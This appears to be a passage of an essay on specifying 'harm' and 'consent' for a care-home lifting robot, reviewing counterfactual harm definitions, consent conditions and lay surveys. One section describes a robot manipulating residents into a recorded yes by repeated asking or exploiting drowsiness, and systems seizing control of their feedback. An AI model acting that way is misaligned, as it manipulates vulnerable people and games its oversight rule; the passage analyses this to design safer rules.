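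The difference between harm and strict harm matters in emergencies. Suppose the resident was sliding out of her chair, and without the grip she would have fallen and broken her hip, with a utility of 0.2. To apply AC2, we hold "she falls" at false and remove the grip. She then has neither a bruise nor a fracture, so her utility is 1.0, which satisfies H2. With a default of 0.9, the grip harmed her, but not strictly, because H3 requires comparing the actual outcome with what would really have happened without the grip, which was much worse.

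Most people would find "the catch harmed her" an odd thing to say, and the ordinary verdict can also change when the model becomes more detailed. Suppose the engineer starts with the model that has only two actions, lifting her or leaving her in bed, and adds a variable for the prolonged pressure on her hip that causes the sore. We can now hold that pressure at zero while leaving her in bed, so that she gets neither sore nor bruise. The ordinary verdict on the robot's lift then changes to harmful, although the morning's events are the same. The lift still isn't strictly harmful, so strict harm is the better candidate for a safety rule that has to survive changes to the model.

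### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the result with what a *default action* would have led to. Their starting point is the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, by which an act harms somebody if they would have been better off without it. They let the user choose the comparison, which need not be doing nothing. For outcomes that one can list, their formula is

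> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over the possible outcomes y*.

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and ā the default action. Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have had, and U is the person's utility. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, weighting each possible default outcome by its probability given a, x and y. The "max" sets the difference to zero where the default would have left the person worse off. Those cases count towards a separate total for benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

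If the default is leaving the resident in bed, the robot's lift did no harm and brought a benefit of 0.2, because 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the default is a nurse's lift, the harm was 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If her skin bruises so easily that a nurse would have left the same bruise with probability 0.25, the harm was 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Unlike the simple reading "skin in a worse state than if a nurse had done the lift", the formula can account for uncertainty about whether the nurse would have left the bruise.

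Two treatments can have the same results but differ in how much harm they do. In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is the same, but doctors prefer the first, which never kills anyone. With no treatment as the default and survival given a value of 1, the first drug's expected harm is zero. The second's is 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived without it.

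A trial that recorded only who survived could not reveal this difference, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Survival rates of 50% without a drug and 80% with it are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. A world model that gives only the probability of each next state after each action has the same limitation. Two such models can make identical predictions even though their underlying causal equations imply different amounts of harm, so an engineer who wants to use this definition has to supply the equations as well. Richens and colleagues describe how to compute an upper bound on harm when the equations are unknown. A cautious verifier would use that bound, which is 0.2 for both drugs, and would therefore treat the harmless one as suspect.

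They also prove that for any objective computed only from the circumstances, the action and the outcome, if the person cares enough about outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which a system maximizing that objective will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains there. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem doesn't show that care homes are likely to undergo such a change, but it does mean that no force limit or bruise penalty can replace counterfactual comparisons in every environment.

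Richens and colleagues applied the definition to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model fitted to data from several randomized trials, took the reduction in symptoms as the patient's utility, and set the default to a dose of zero. The system maximized utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With λ = 0 the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 it was 17.3 mg. Near the top dose, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so giving up 0.2% of the effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

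These figures depend on how the model defines "harm". A patient is harmed only if their symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects do not count, since utility depends only on symptoms. The calculation also relies on the model's equations for how the same patient would respond to two different doses, because no trial can directly observe both responses.

### Where the two definitions disagree

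Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is whatever the guidelines recommend, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero, even though the drug plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default for this question should be no treatment. This gives the right verdict, but only because they choose the default after seeing which verdict they want. The care home would be tempted to do the same, and if it chose the robot's own standard lift as the default, no standard lift could ever count as harmful.

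Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under the definition with a default utility, we may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Under H3 this is also strict harm, because the real outcome is equally bad whichever choice the officer makes. This seems wrong, so strict harm can lead to odd verdicts too.

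Another pair of cases suggests that no formula of this kind will match intuition everywhere. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues give both stories the same causal equations and the same ranking of outcomes, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by counting only the direct effect of the theft but all the effects of the shot. Beckers and colleagues criticise this method in general for giving the modeller a significant extra degree of freedom in choosing which causal paths to count. They are right, though choosing a default utility also lets the modeller adjust the result.

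For the care home, a default action is easier to justify than a default utility. The staff know what a nurse's lift involves and have records of how residents fared after one, but they have no such records for setting a utility threshold at 0.9. Under a utility threshold, a resident in excellent condition can also lose quite a lot before she counts as harmed. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief and is still rich. One could raise the winner's default utility to match the new fortune, but that would amount to comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the theft.

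### Choices that the formulas leave open

Somebody has to make several decisions before either definition gives a definite answer. These settings are all defensible, but they change the verdict on the same lift. The default action is a nurse's lift unless the table lists another.

| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose utility | The resident, who bruises often and doesn't mind, rates the lift 1.0: no harm | Her daughter rates it 0.7: harm of 0.3 |
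| Default action | Staying in bed: no harm | A nurse's lift: harm of 0.2 |
| Time span, compared with staying in bed | One day, before a sore has formed, when staying in bed rates 0.95: harm of 0.15 | Two weeks, by which time it rates 0.6: no harm |
| Threshold | Any shortfall counts: harmful | Only a shortfall above 0.25 counts: not harmful |

Beckers and colleagues usually judge harm by the affected person's utility, but they allow exceptions. For example, one may prefer the parent's view when deciding whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child. This exception is risky in a care home, because staff could use it to overrule any resident they consider childish.

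The default can be set for a whole policy instead of a single act. In another of their examples, software that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would have found. The hospital argues that using the software was the best policy, and that the comparison should therefore include only results possible under it. The care home's manager could say the same if the robot bruises fewer residents than nurses do. Her argument might justify buying the robot, but the resident could still have been worse off at 9:40. The rule is about particular contacts, so this lift should be compared with another way of doing it.

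Somebody also has to choose whose causal model to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a measure of harm relative to an AI agent's internal model. It is the harm the agent would expect from a different decision, given that a baseline decision turned out harmless. This measure is useful for studying what an agent is likely to do, but it would be a weak safety rule, because a robot that wrongly believed nurses bruise everyone would conclude that its own grip did no harm. The home should run the comparison on a model that people other than the robot's maker have checked.

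Suppose that over a month one gripper does 0.01 units of harm to each of a hundred residents, while another does 1.0 units to a single resident. The totals are equal, but few people would call the grippers equally good. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper on degrees of harm and totals across people, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue that adding up each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate. A rule that forbids every harmful contact avoids the need to add up harms, but a planner that has to choose between two residents who both need help must weigh harm to one against harm to the other.

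### Whether any specification can be complete

Some researchers think that no amount of care with these choices will be enough. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system in which the meaning of harm comes from outside the specification. A later summary, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, gives the argument in a compact form. Like Bengio and colleagues, Young treats harm as a random variable. Call the true verdict O and the specification S. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before one knows anything about the case. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that

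> if H(O) > 0, then I(O; S) < H(O).

Young's result depends on two assumptions, that harm is ambiguous or dependent on context, which Young expresses as H(O) > 0, and that harm is external, meaning that the specification does not itself settle what counts as harm. Young derives the result from externality and the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

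The derivation has a gap, because the data processing inequality allows the two sides to be equal. If O is the toss of a fair coin and S is an accurate record of the toss, both sides are one bit, although the coin is external to the record. The inequality is strict only if "external" means that no specification ever fully determines the verdict, which is the conclusion the derivation is supposed to prove. The other assumption, that H(O) is above zero, is also weaker than it looks, because it holds for any concept that applies to some cases and not to others, including an unambiguous one such as "weighs more than 50 kg".

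A specification of harm can use only the state of the world model, so if people who know the complete state still disagree about whether something was harmful, no specification can match all their verdicts. Suppose half of all lifts leave no mark, and everyone calls them harmless. The other half leave a painless bruise, which half the residents call harmful. A randomly chosen resident's verdict on a random lift has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, and 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain even when the state is known. The best possible specification therefore captures 0.31 bits, or 38% of the verdict's entropy.

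Dalrymple and colleagues don't need completeness for most purposes, because a guarantee can rest on a conservative condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety. In the example, the rule "leave no mark" captures only 38% of the information, yet it permits no lift that any resident would call harmful. The rule gives complete protection despite its low score on I(O; S)/H(O), the ratio Young proposes as a measure of how well aligned a system is. But it is less useful, because it forbids many lifts that half the residents would accept.

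Even with this reply, someone still has to show that the condition is sufficient, which is a claim about harm. That claim is easier to defend than a full definition, because one need only check that the condition allows nothing harmful and can ignore any harmless cases it rules out. But it can still be false. DGUV's sheet calls its force limits "sufficiently conservative", which may be true in a factory, but a grip at little more than half the forearm limit bruised the resident.

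A rule that forbids harm may be impossible to follow. If harm is measured against a default in which a nurse lifts the resident, the robot causes a harm of 0.2 by lifting her and 0.4 by leaving her in bed. When no nurse is on duty, every available action is harmful, and the rule doesn't help the robot choose among them.

Young's remedy is to build limits on force, speed and reach into the hardware, where faulty software cannot override them. This is the same kind of sufficient condition. It would be useful in the care home, but somebody would still have to choose the force limit, and the industrial table shows that a precise limit can still be wrong for the person in the bed.

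### A binding for the care home

The home needs one condition that the robot must obey during a lift and another that people can use to judge the lift afterwards. This version is also invented.

| When | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| During the lift | The force stays below a limit that a nurse has set for this resident's skin. If she cries out or pulls away, the robot lowers her gently and calls for help. |
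| Afterwards | Harmful(c, b): over the two weeks after contact c, resident b rates her condition lower than she would probably have rated it if a nurse had done the lift. If no nurse could have come, the comparison is with staying where she was. |

The condition used during the lift is meant to be sufficient for safety, and the later judgement provides evidence about whether it is. Each harmful lift that stayed within the limit shows that the limit was too high or that force was the wrong thing to measure. The resident's own rating can reflect pain and fear, which the world model has no variables for, but the model would then need a variable for the rating itself. If a resident cannot give a rating, someone who knows her well would have to estimate it. Staff would estimate the nurse's result from earlier lifts of the same resident.

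Under this binding, the 9:40 grip was harmful if a nurse was available and would have left no bruise. The binding also reduces the twelve specifications that remained after settling "person" to three, one for each reading of "consented". The robot violated two of these if the grip was harmful, and none if a nurse would have bruised her just as badly.

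## Consent: from a recorded yes to a valid permission

Three versions of the care-home rule remain, one for each reading of "consented". Consent is harder to determine from a state than personhood or harm, because it is an act that changes what others may do. The robot may hold the resident's forearm if she agreed to the grip, but not otherwise. Her arm, the gripper and the force can be identical in both cases, so the model has to retain information from an earlier conversation.

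Even a full record of that conversation doesn't settle whether her yes was valid. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers borrows the legal theorist Peter Westen's distinction. *Factual consent* is a state of mind, the willingness to go along with what somebody proposes. *Legal consent* is consent that makes the conduct permissible. Somebody who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has consented factually but not legally. On the standard philosophical account, valid consent must be knowing, competent and free. Fraud undermines the knowledge, incapacity the competence and coercion the freedom. A recording of her yes doesn't directly show whether any of these conditions was met.

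### Why a ban on intrusion needs a consent variable

A rule that mentions only bodies and forces cannot account for consent, as an example in David Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* shows. A patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI system that protected bodily boundaries but could not register the patient's agreement would block the operation. Exempting operations that do more good than harm would not fix this, since the system would then also allow a beneficial operation on a patient who had refused it. The model needs a variable whose value the patient can set. Dalrymple hoped that Andrew Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would eventually supply the procedure for setting it, but did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

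The care home's rule has such a variable, but it uses consent only to excuse harm. Suppose a resident refuses to be lifted and the robot lifts her anyway, so gently that she is no worse off than after a nurse's lift. The contact is not Harmful, so the robot has followed the rule. Dalrymple treats disrespect for autonomy as a wrong separate from harm, and the home needs another rule for it, such as "never begin a lift that the resident has refused". Both rules would rely on the same record of what she said.

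### Eight conditions and how a robot could know them

Medical ethicists have worked on the conditions for valid consent since the 1970s. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, list them as capacity, adequate information and voluntary choice. They add that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a clear affirmative act, separate agreement to each purpose, and the ability to withdraw at any time. The care home has to track all of these, along with a condition for machines that pass tasks to one another.

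| Condition | Variable | How the robot could know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Actions and body regions that the question named | Observed |
| Time window | Minutes since the yes | Observed |
| Disclosure | What somebody told her about the risks, and whether it was true | Words observed, truth checked against the world model |
| Understanding | Whether she knows what will happen | Inferred, for example from her own description of the lift |
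| Capacity | Whether she can make this decision today | Inferred by a clinician, who sets a flag |
| Absence of pressure | Whether she felt free to refuse | Inferred from who asked, how often, and what would follow a refusal |
| Withdrawal | A later no, a cry, or pulling away | Observed if she shows it |
| Delegation | Which machine she answered, and whether it may pass the permission on | Observed |

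A recorded yes is valid only if all the inferred conditions hold, so small failure rates add up. Suppose understanding, capacity and freedom from pressure are each present in 95% of recorded yeses. If the three are independent, all of them are present in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. About one recorded yes in seven would then be invalid, even if every yes was recorded accurately.

Withdrawal is easy to observe but can be hard to act on. Pistilli and Trevelin write mainly about generative AI, where people can quickly agree to the use of their data but cannot take it back in the same way, because its influence remains in the trained model. A robot lifting a resident can still end the contact, but it can't simply open its gripper if she says no in mid-air. The specification has to define what a withdrawal requires at each stage of the lift, such as lowering her slowly to the nearest safe surface.

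Recording more of these variables also puts people's privacy at risk. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 experts considered how to trace errors made by AI agents. They warn that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance, and that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. A robot that stored every bedside conversation as evidence of consent would also need residents' consent to the recordings.

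### A consent record for robots

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a format for the record, with robots in mind that delegate tasks to other robots:

> C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the consenting person, A is the set of permitted actions, and S is the set of permitted places, which can be rooms or regions of the body. T gives the start and end times, and E lists the actions the person has expressly excluded. P is 1 if a robot may pass the permission on to another robot and 0 if it may not. It defaults to 0.

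The resident's yes at 9:00 fills in some of these fields and leaves others open:

| Field | Content after the yes at 9:00 | Does the grip at 9:40 fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | The resident | Yes |
| A | Lifting | Yes |
| S | She named no body region | Yes if a blank means "anywhere", no if it means "nowhere" |
| T | From 9:00, with no end stated | No if the home applies a 30-minute window, yes if the window is open |
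| E | Nothing | Yes |
| P | 0 | Yes, because the same robot did the lift |

If the window is 30 minutes, her yes lapsed at 9:30 and the robot had no permission at 9:40, but if there is no time limit, it still had permission. She said nothing that settles which window applies, so whoever sets the default for an empty field decides whether she consented. The length of the window is also a proxy for whether anything has changed, since she might keep the same view all day or change her mind after five minutes because her shoulder has started to ache.

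Haklidir adds a check that would run before each action. It computes a score

> Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A(S).

IR measures how irreversible the action is, Δt is the time since consent as a share of the longest period allowed, D is the length of the delegation chain as a share of the longest chain allowed, and A(S) is the ambiguity of what the person agreed to. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot must ask again or involve a human.

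In Haklidir's worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates the delivery of a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which assigns a bedside robot to give it to the patient. The bedside robot must ask the patient first if a weighted score is above 0.45. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, while elapsed time, chain length and ambiguity have weights of 0.2 each. Here irreversibility is 0.6, three of the permitted eight hours have passed, the chain has three of at most five robots, and ambiguity is 0.3. The score is 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, so the robot must ask. Moving a pillow would score 0.215 and could go ahead without asking.

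Suppose the grip at 9:40 has an irreversibility of 0.7 and an ambiguity of 0.3. Forty minutes is 0.083 of eight hours, and a chain of one robot is 0.2 of the maximum. With the same weights, the score is about 0.40, so on this test the robot could have gone ahead. But Haklidir also has a fixed rule that overrides the score, and under that rule the robot had to ask again. The rule requires fresh consent for any action with an irreversibility of at least 0.7, and physical contact with a vulnerable person is one of the examples.

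The fixed rule is the better of the two tests because each condition for valid consent is necessary, and a weighted sum lets a good value for one condition make up for a bad value for another. With these weights, even a yes that has just reached its eight-hour limit adds only 0.2 to the score. However, the care robot's whole job is contact, so if it needed fresh consent each time, it would ask a resident whom it lifts eight times a day about 2,900 times a year. Haklidir warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them out of habit, and a habitual yes is weak evidence of what somebody wants.

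There are no test results for any of this. Haklidir describes the notation as conceptual scaffolding and leaves later studies to calibrate the weights and the threshold. The tuple covers the conditions that a robot can observe and has no field for disclosure, understanding or capacity. The framework does not yet model withdrawal and cannot detect coercion. Existing law doesn't supply what is missing either. By Haklidir's analysis, the GDPR's model of consent was made for data processing, not physical acts, and the EU's Machinery Regulation makes manufacturers assess hazards but doesn't require robots to check that anybody has agreed.

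*Anumati* (2026) models the life of a software agent's consent record as a state machine and verifies it with a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states for violations. One verified property is that no agent performs a task unless the chain of records contains an acceptance, which may be conditional. Another is that no task runs if the calling agent's capabilities have changed since the record was made. Under this second property, the care home resident's yes would no longer permit the task if engineers fitted a stronger gripper at 9:20.

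The check covers only systems up to a fixed size, and a proof for all sizes would need other techniques. The first property requires only one acceptance somewhere in the chain, so on its own it would still hold after a later record withdrew that acceptance. The verified properties concern records, so they would also hold if the person who accepted had misheard the question.

### What laypeople count as consent

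Sommers tested whether ordinary people share the conditions described so far, which come from philosophers, lawyers and doctors, and found a large difference over deception. American adults read short stories in which one person lies to get another's agreement. In every story, the victim would refuse if they knew the truth, and the liar knows this. In one, Marvin would refuse an ankle operation if he had to pay for it himself. His surgeon falsely says that his insurance will cover it, and Marvin agrees. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the victim consented.

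| Lie | Participants | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police misstate what they are searching a flat for | 58 | 82 |
| A man says he is unmarried before sex | 100 | 77 |
| A seller says a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A surgeon says insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 67 |
| A man denies having HIV before sex and transmits it | 52 | 49 |

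In the surgery story, 66% of participants gave a rating above the midpoint and 35% gave the maximum. In the story about the unmarried man, only 12% rated consent below 50. These participants still disapproved of the lie, rating the man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. A nationally representative sample also judged the first five stories, and most respondents again saw consent in each.

Sommers tested whether the participants meant only that the victim had said yes (factual consent) by comparing a lie with a threat. Of 111 people, some read that a man lied about being married, and others that he threatened to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him. She agreed in both stories, and a separate group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The mean rating for consent was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. In a further test with 151 people, getting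 the woman very drunk also lowered the rating well below that for a lie. Laypeople therefore apply conditions to a yes, and they mostly agree with the experts about coercion and incapacity.

The evidence is weaker for the kind of case closest to a care home. In another experiment, 101 people read about a surgeon who corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for something else. The mean rating for consent was 8 when she had refused and 42, still below the midpoint, when she had agreed because of a lie about insurance. Asked to vote as jurors, 60% of those who read about the lie said that the surgeon had committed battery, meaning that he touched her without authorization. So a lie weakens consent less than a refusal does, but laypeople do not always regard deceived patients as consenting.

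The content of the lie matters too. When a man got into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and let her think that he was his brother, the mean consent rating was only 26 out of 100. This could be because people care a lot about whom they sleep with, or because the lie changes what the act is. An experiment with 604 people separated the two explanations. In one of its stories, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to be useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything new, which matters a lot to Brett. In the other, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears, which matters much less to Brett. Participants saw less consent in the version about the ears, a pattern that held across this story and two others, about a tattoo and a purchase.

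Sommers concludes that laypeople treat consent as void when a lie concerns the essence of the act. Lawyers draw a similar line between "fraud in the factum", which concerns the act itself, and "fraud in the inducement", which concerns a reason for agreeing to it. Critics object that where a lie falls depends on how one describes the act. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looks for a measure of essence that doesn't rely on judgements about consent, using two linguistic tests of how people mentally represent actions. The "by" test predicted judgements of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. This is some evidence that the line is real, but the result depends on the choice of test, so it does not yet provide a recognition rule.

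Lay and expert meanings of consent also differ over how somebody reaches a decision. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, distinguish having the capacity to decide well from using it. In their first study, 364 people read about somebody who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. The person either weighs the decision carefully, is able to weigh it but says yes without thinking, or is unable to weigh it. Participants rated how valid the consent was on a seven-point scale.

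| The person who says yes | First study (364 people) | Second study (384 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is capable and thinks it through | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Is capable but does not | 6.38 | 5.93 |
| Is incapable | 4.78 | 5.21 |

The second study covered only surgery and made the bad decisions more concrete. The patient acted on impulse, gave in to peer pressure, ignored available information or followed a superstition, and surgery was the wrong choice for him. Participants still saw his consent as about equally valid, provided he was capable of deciding better. Many philosophers and bioethicists disagree, because they think the decision itself has to be rational or informed. The lay view is easier to model, because it needs the flag for capacity but no variable for whether the resident thought about the lift. However, the flag would have a smaller effect than one might expect, since even the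 incapable patient's consent got a mean rating above 4, the middle of the scale.

### One false sentence, two verdicts

In another version of the incident, a member of staff asks the resident at 9:35 whether the robot may lift her by the forearm, and tells her that its grip never leaves a mark, knowing this is false. The resident bruises easily, dislikes it, and would have refused if she had known. She is capable of deciding and says yes without pressure from anyone. The robot grips her at 9:40, and the next day she has a bruise that a nurse's lift would not have caused.

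An engineer who follows the experts would write that Consented requires a yes, capacity, freedom from pressure, and no false statement that changed her answer. An engineer who follows the lay pattern would use the same world model and the same facts, but replace the last condition with "no false statement about what the act is".

| What she was falsely told | Expert grounding | Lay grounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
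| The grip leaves no mark | No consent: violation | Consent: no violation |
| The robot will hold her round the waist | No consent: violation | No consent: violation |

The lay column is an extrapolation from Sommers's stories about other lies, since nobody has asked the public about this one. Her stories also involve only deliberate lies, so they offer little guidance if the staff member believed the manufacturer's brochure.

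The expert condition is counterfactual, so somebody has to run the world model again with a true statement about bruising and estimate whether the resident would still have said yes. That requires a model of her preferences. The lay condition needs only a list of the features that define the act, such as the action, the body region and who performs it, which the robot can compare with the wording of the question. This is easier to check, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because consent would remain valid whatever the manufacturer said about bruising. The surveys can't show which meaning should govern the robot.

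### When the system can produce the yes

A capable system can also bring about a recorded yes. Suppose the care robot loses time whenever a resident refuses. It can get a yes without lying to her, by asking repeatedly. If a resident who would rather stay in bed gives in to any one request with probability 0.2, and her answers are independent, then ten requests produce at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A robot that learns from experience could also discover that residents agree more often when they are drowsy, or when it mentions how busy the nurses are. A rule that requires a recorded yes before every lift would then reward the robot for being good at getting residents to say yes.

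Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the general problem that a system trained on human feedback may do best by taking control of the feedback instead of doing what people want. They also accept that it may not be possible to build an accurate and readable model of human behaviour. They therefore propose modelling people *nondeterministically*. The verifier checks the specification against a set of possible behaviours, so nobody has to predict how a resident will respond to a persuasive robot.

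This deals with prediction errors but not with an invalid yes. Suppose the set contains three behaviours: she agrees at once, she refuses every time, or she gives in at the tenth request. A robot that keeps asking, and lifts her only after a yes, satisfies "no lift without a recorded yes" in all three cases. The verifier correctly passes it, because the specification counts the tenth yes as consent. Adding more behaviours would not change the result. If the specification also allows only one request an hour, the same robot fails whenever her first answer is no, and the verifier will find the failure.

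Nondeterminism therefore helps only when the specification restricts the robot's own conduct. Such restrictions are easier to check than the resident's state of mind, but they must cover every method of persuasion, and a clever system may find one that nobody listed. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI concede that their methods are less suited to problems that depend on how an individual person acts.

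Removing a system's motive to obtain a yes is more robust than listing the methods it might use to get one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications under which a system has no incentive to influence the outside world, though they add that these have their own difficulties. The care home could use a narrow version, in which a refusal counts as a completed task in the robot's schedule, so the robot gains nothing from a yes. One could also define consent counterfactually, by whether the resident would have agreed if a nurse had asked her neutrally. This definition is closer to what matters than any count of requests, but nobody can observe her hypothetical answer directly, and the estimate would come from a model of her that may be wrong.

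For the care home, it is safer to take the asking away from the robot. In the following binding, again invented, Consented(b, c) holds only if:

- a member of staff read b a fixed question that named the action, the body region and the known risk of bruising, and everything in it was true;
- b said yes within the 30 minutes before c, after describing the lift in her own words;
- a nurse had confirmed that day that b could make this decision;
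- nobody had put the question to b more than once in that hour;
- b had not since said no, cried out or pulled away.

The yes at 9:00 fails this test because it was 40 minutes old and the question didn't mention the resident's forearm or the chance of a bruise. With this binding, the three remaining specifications become one, and the robot violated it if a nurse was available and would have left no bruise. The binding follows the experts on deception, because any false statement in the question makes the yes invalid, even if it didn't affect her answer. Under this binding, a resident who cannot make the decision can never consent, so the home has to decide whether somebody else may say yes on her behalf, and the formula needs another variable for that person.

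## Testing the mapping on the people who use the words

The care home now has a written condition for each of the three words, but only the people who drafted the conditions have had a say in them. The residents, their families and the staff used "harm" and "consent" before the robot arrived, and they may mean something else by them. Experiments with formal rules suggest that the home should ask them about incidents rather than ask them to check the glossary.

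### Why people should judge cases and not formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge formulas in signal temporal logic that constrained a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants said whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game and, if not, chose between two reasons. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident.

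Participants also tended to approve formulas. They did well on valid formulas and badly on those that allowed the team to lose. Wrongly approving a formula is the more dangerous mistake, because if the care-home manager approves one she has misunderstood, no later step will catch it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a verification tool applies a formula as written, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

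Siu's result is compatible with Ye and Yin's success in reading formulas back to users in plain English, because the tasks were different. Ye and Yin's users only had to recognize whether a sentence matched what they wanted, while Siu's participants had to foresee every plan that a formula allowed.

Reading back also fails when the English translations of two formulas don't show how the formulas differ. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example from a Java program, in which the original sentence says that an item inserted into a list should then be at the chosen position. A language model translated two candidate formulas back into English, compared the translations with the original sentence and gave both a perfect score. The formulas differed only when the inserted item was "null", meaning no object, so one concrete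 case with a null item was enough to choose between them.

Another option is to ask people for their own definitions. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine everyday concepts in a sentence each. The same people chose which of two descriptions better matched each concept, for example whether a wild oak or a potted orchid was closer to their idea of a plant. Software converted the texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and predicted that people would choose the description closest to their own definition. These predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while people repeated their own choices 89% of the time. Another participant's definition predicted the choice almost as well, at 60.6%. The software and the 150-character limit may explain part of this weak result. Even so, a resident's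 definition of harm is probably a poor guide to whether she would call a particular bruise harm.

### Finding cases on which the readings disagree

Most incidents are no use for choosing between readings, because all the readings give the same verdict on them. The home can find useful ones as follows:

1. Take two readings of a word.
2. Search the world model for a state in which one reading is true and the other false.
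3. Describe that state in a few plain sentences and ask people whether the word applies.
4. Drop or revise any reading that their verdicts contradict, and repeat with those that remain.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this for temporal logic. In their example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. A rival formula requires only that some delivery follow every pickup. The program finds a sequence that only the rival allows (pickup, pickup, delivery) and asks the user whether it is acceptable. The user says no, so the program removes the rival and every other formula that allows the sequence. If two formulas allow exactly the same sequences, they are equivalent, and the program discards one without asking the user.

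In tests, the program always found the intended formula when it compared all the rival formulas, sometimes millions of them. It started with ten labelled examples and needed 6.2 more answers on average. For tasks in a specific environment, where its questions covered only sequences that could happen there, it needed an average of 2.5. The care home should restrict its search in the same way, or its questions to residents may include one about an open wound from a contact with zero force. A simulated user who never made a mistake gave all the answers in these tests.

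The table shows four invented cases for the care home. The first three concern the four earlier readings of "harmful": force above 100 N, force above 80 N, a bruise or open wound within a day, and skin in a worse state than after a nurse's lift.

| Case | What people read | What it separates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The robot grips a resident's forearm about as hard as a nine-kilogram weight would press. Her skin is still red the next day. A nurse's lift would have left no redness. Did the robot harm her? | Yes under the 80 N limit and the comparison with a nurse. No under the 100 N limit and the bruise reading. |
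| B | The robot grips her about as hard as a seven-kilogram weight would press. She has a bruise the next day. A nurse's lift would have left none. Did the robot harm her? | Yes under the bruise reading and the comparison with a nurse. No under both force limits. |
| C | The grip is as hard as in case B. It hurts her throughout the lift but leaves no mark. Did the robot harm her? | No under all four readings. A yes shows that they leave something out. |
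| D | At 9:30 a resident says yes to being lifted. At 9:40 the robot lifts her by the forearm, which nobody had mentioned. Did she consent to the grip? | Yes if agreeing to the lift is enough. No if the question has to name the forearm. |

Each combination of answers to cases A and B fits only one of the four readings. No to both fits the 100 N limit, yes to both fits the comparison with a nurse, yes to A alone fits the 80 N limit, and yes to B alone fits the bruise reading. Case D is the same as the original incident, except that the resident's yes is 10 minutes old instead of 40. At 40 minutes, people who answered no might be objecting to the delay and not to the grip.

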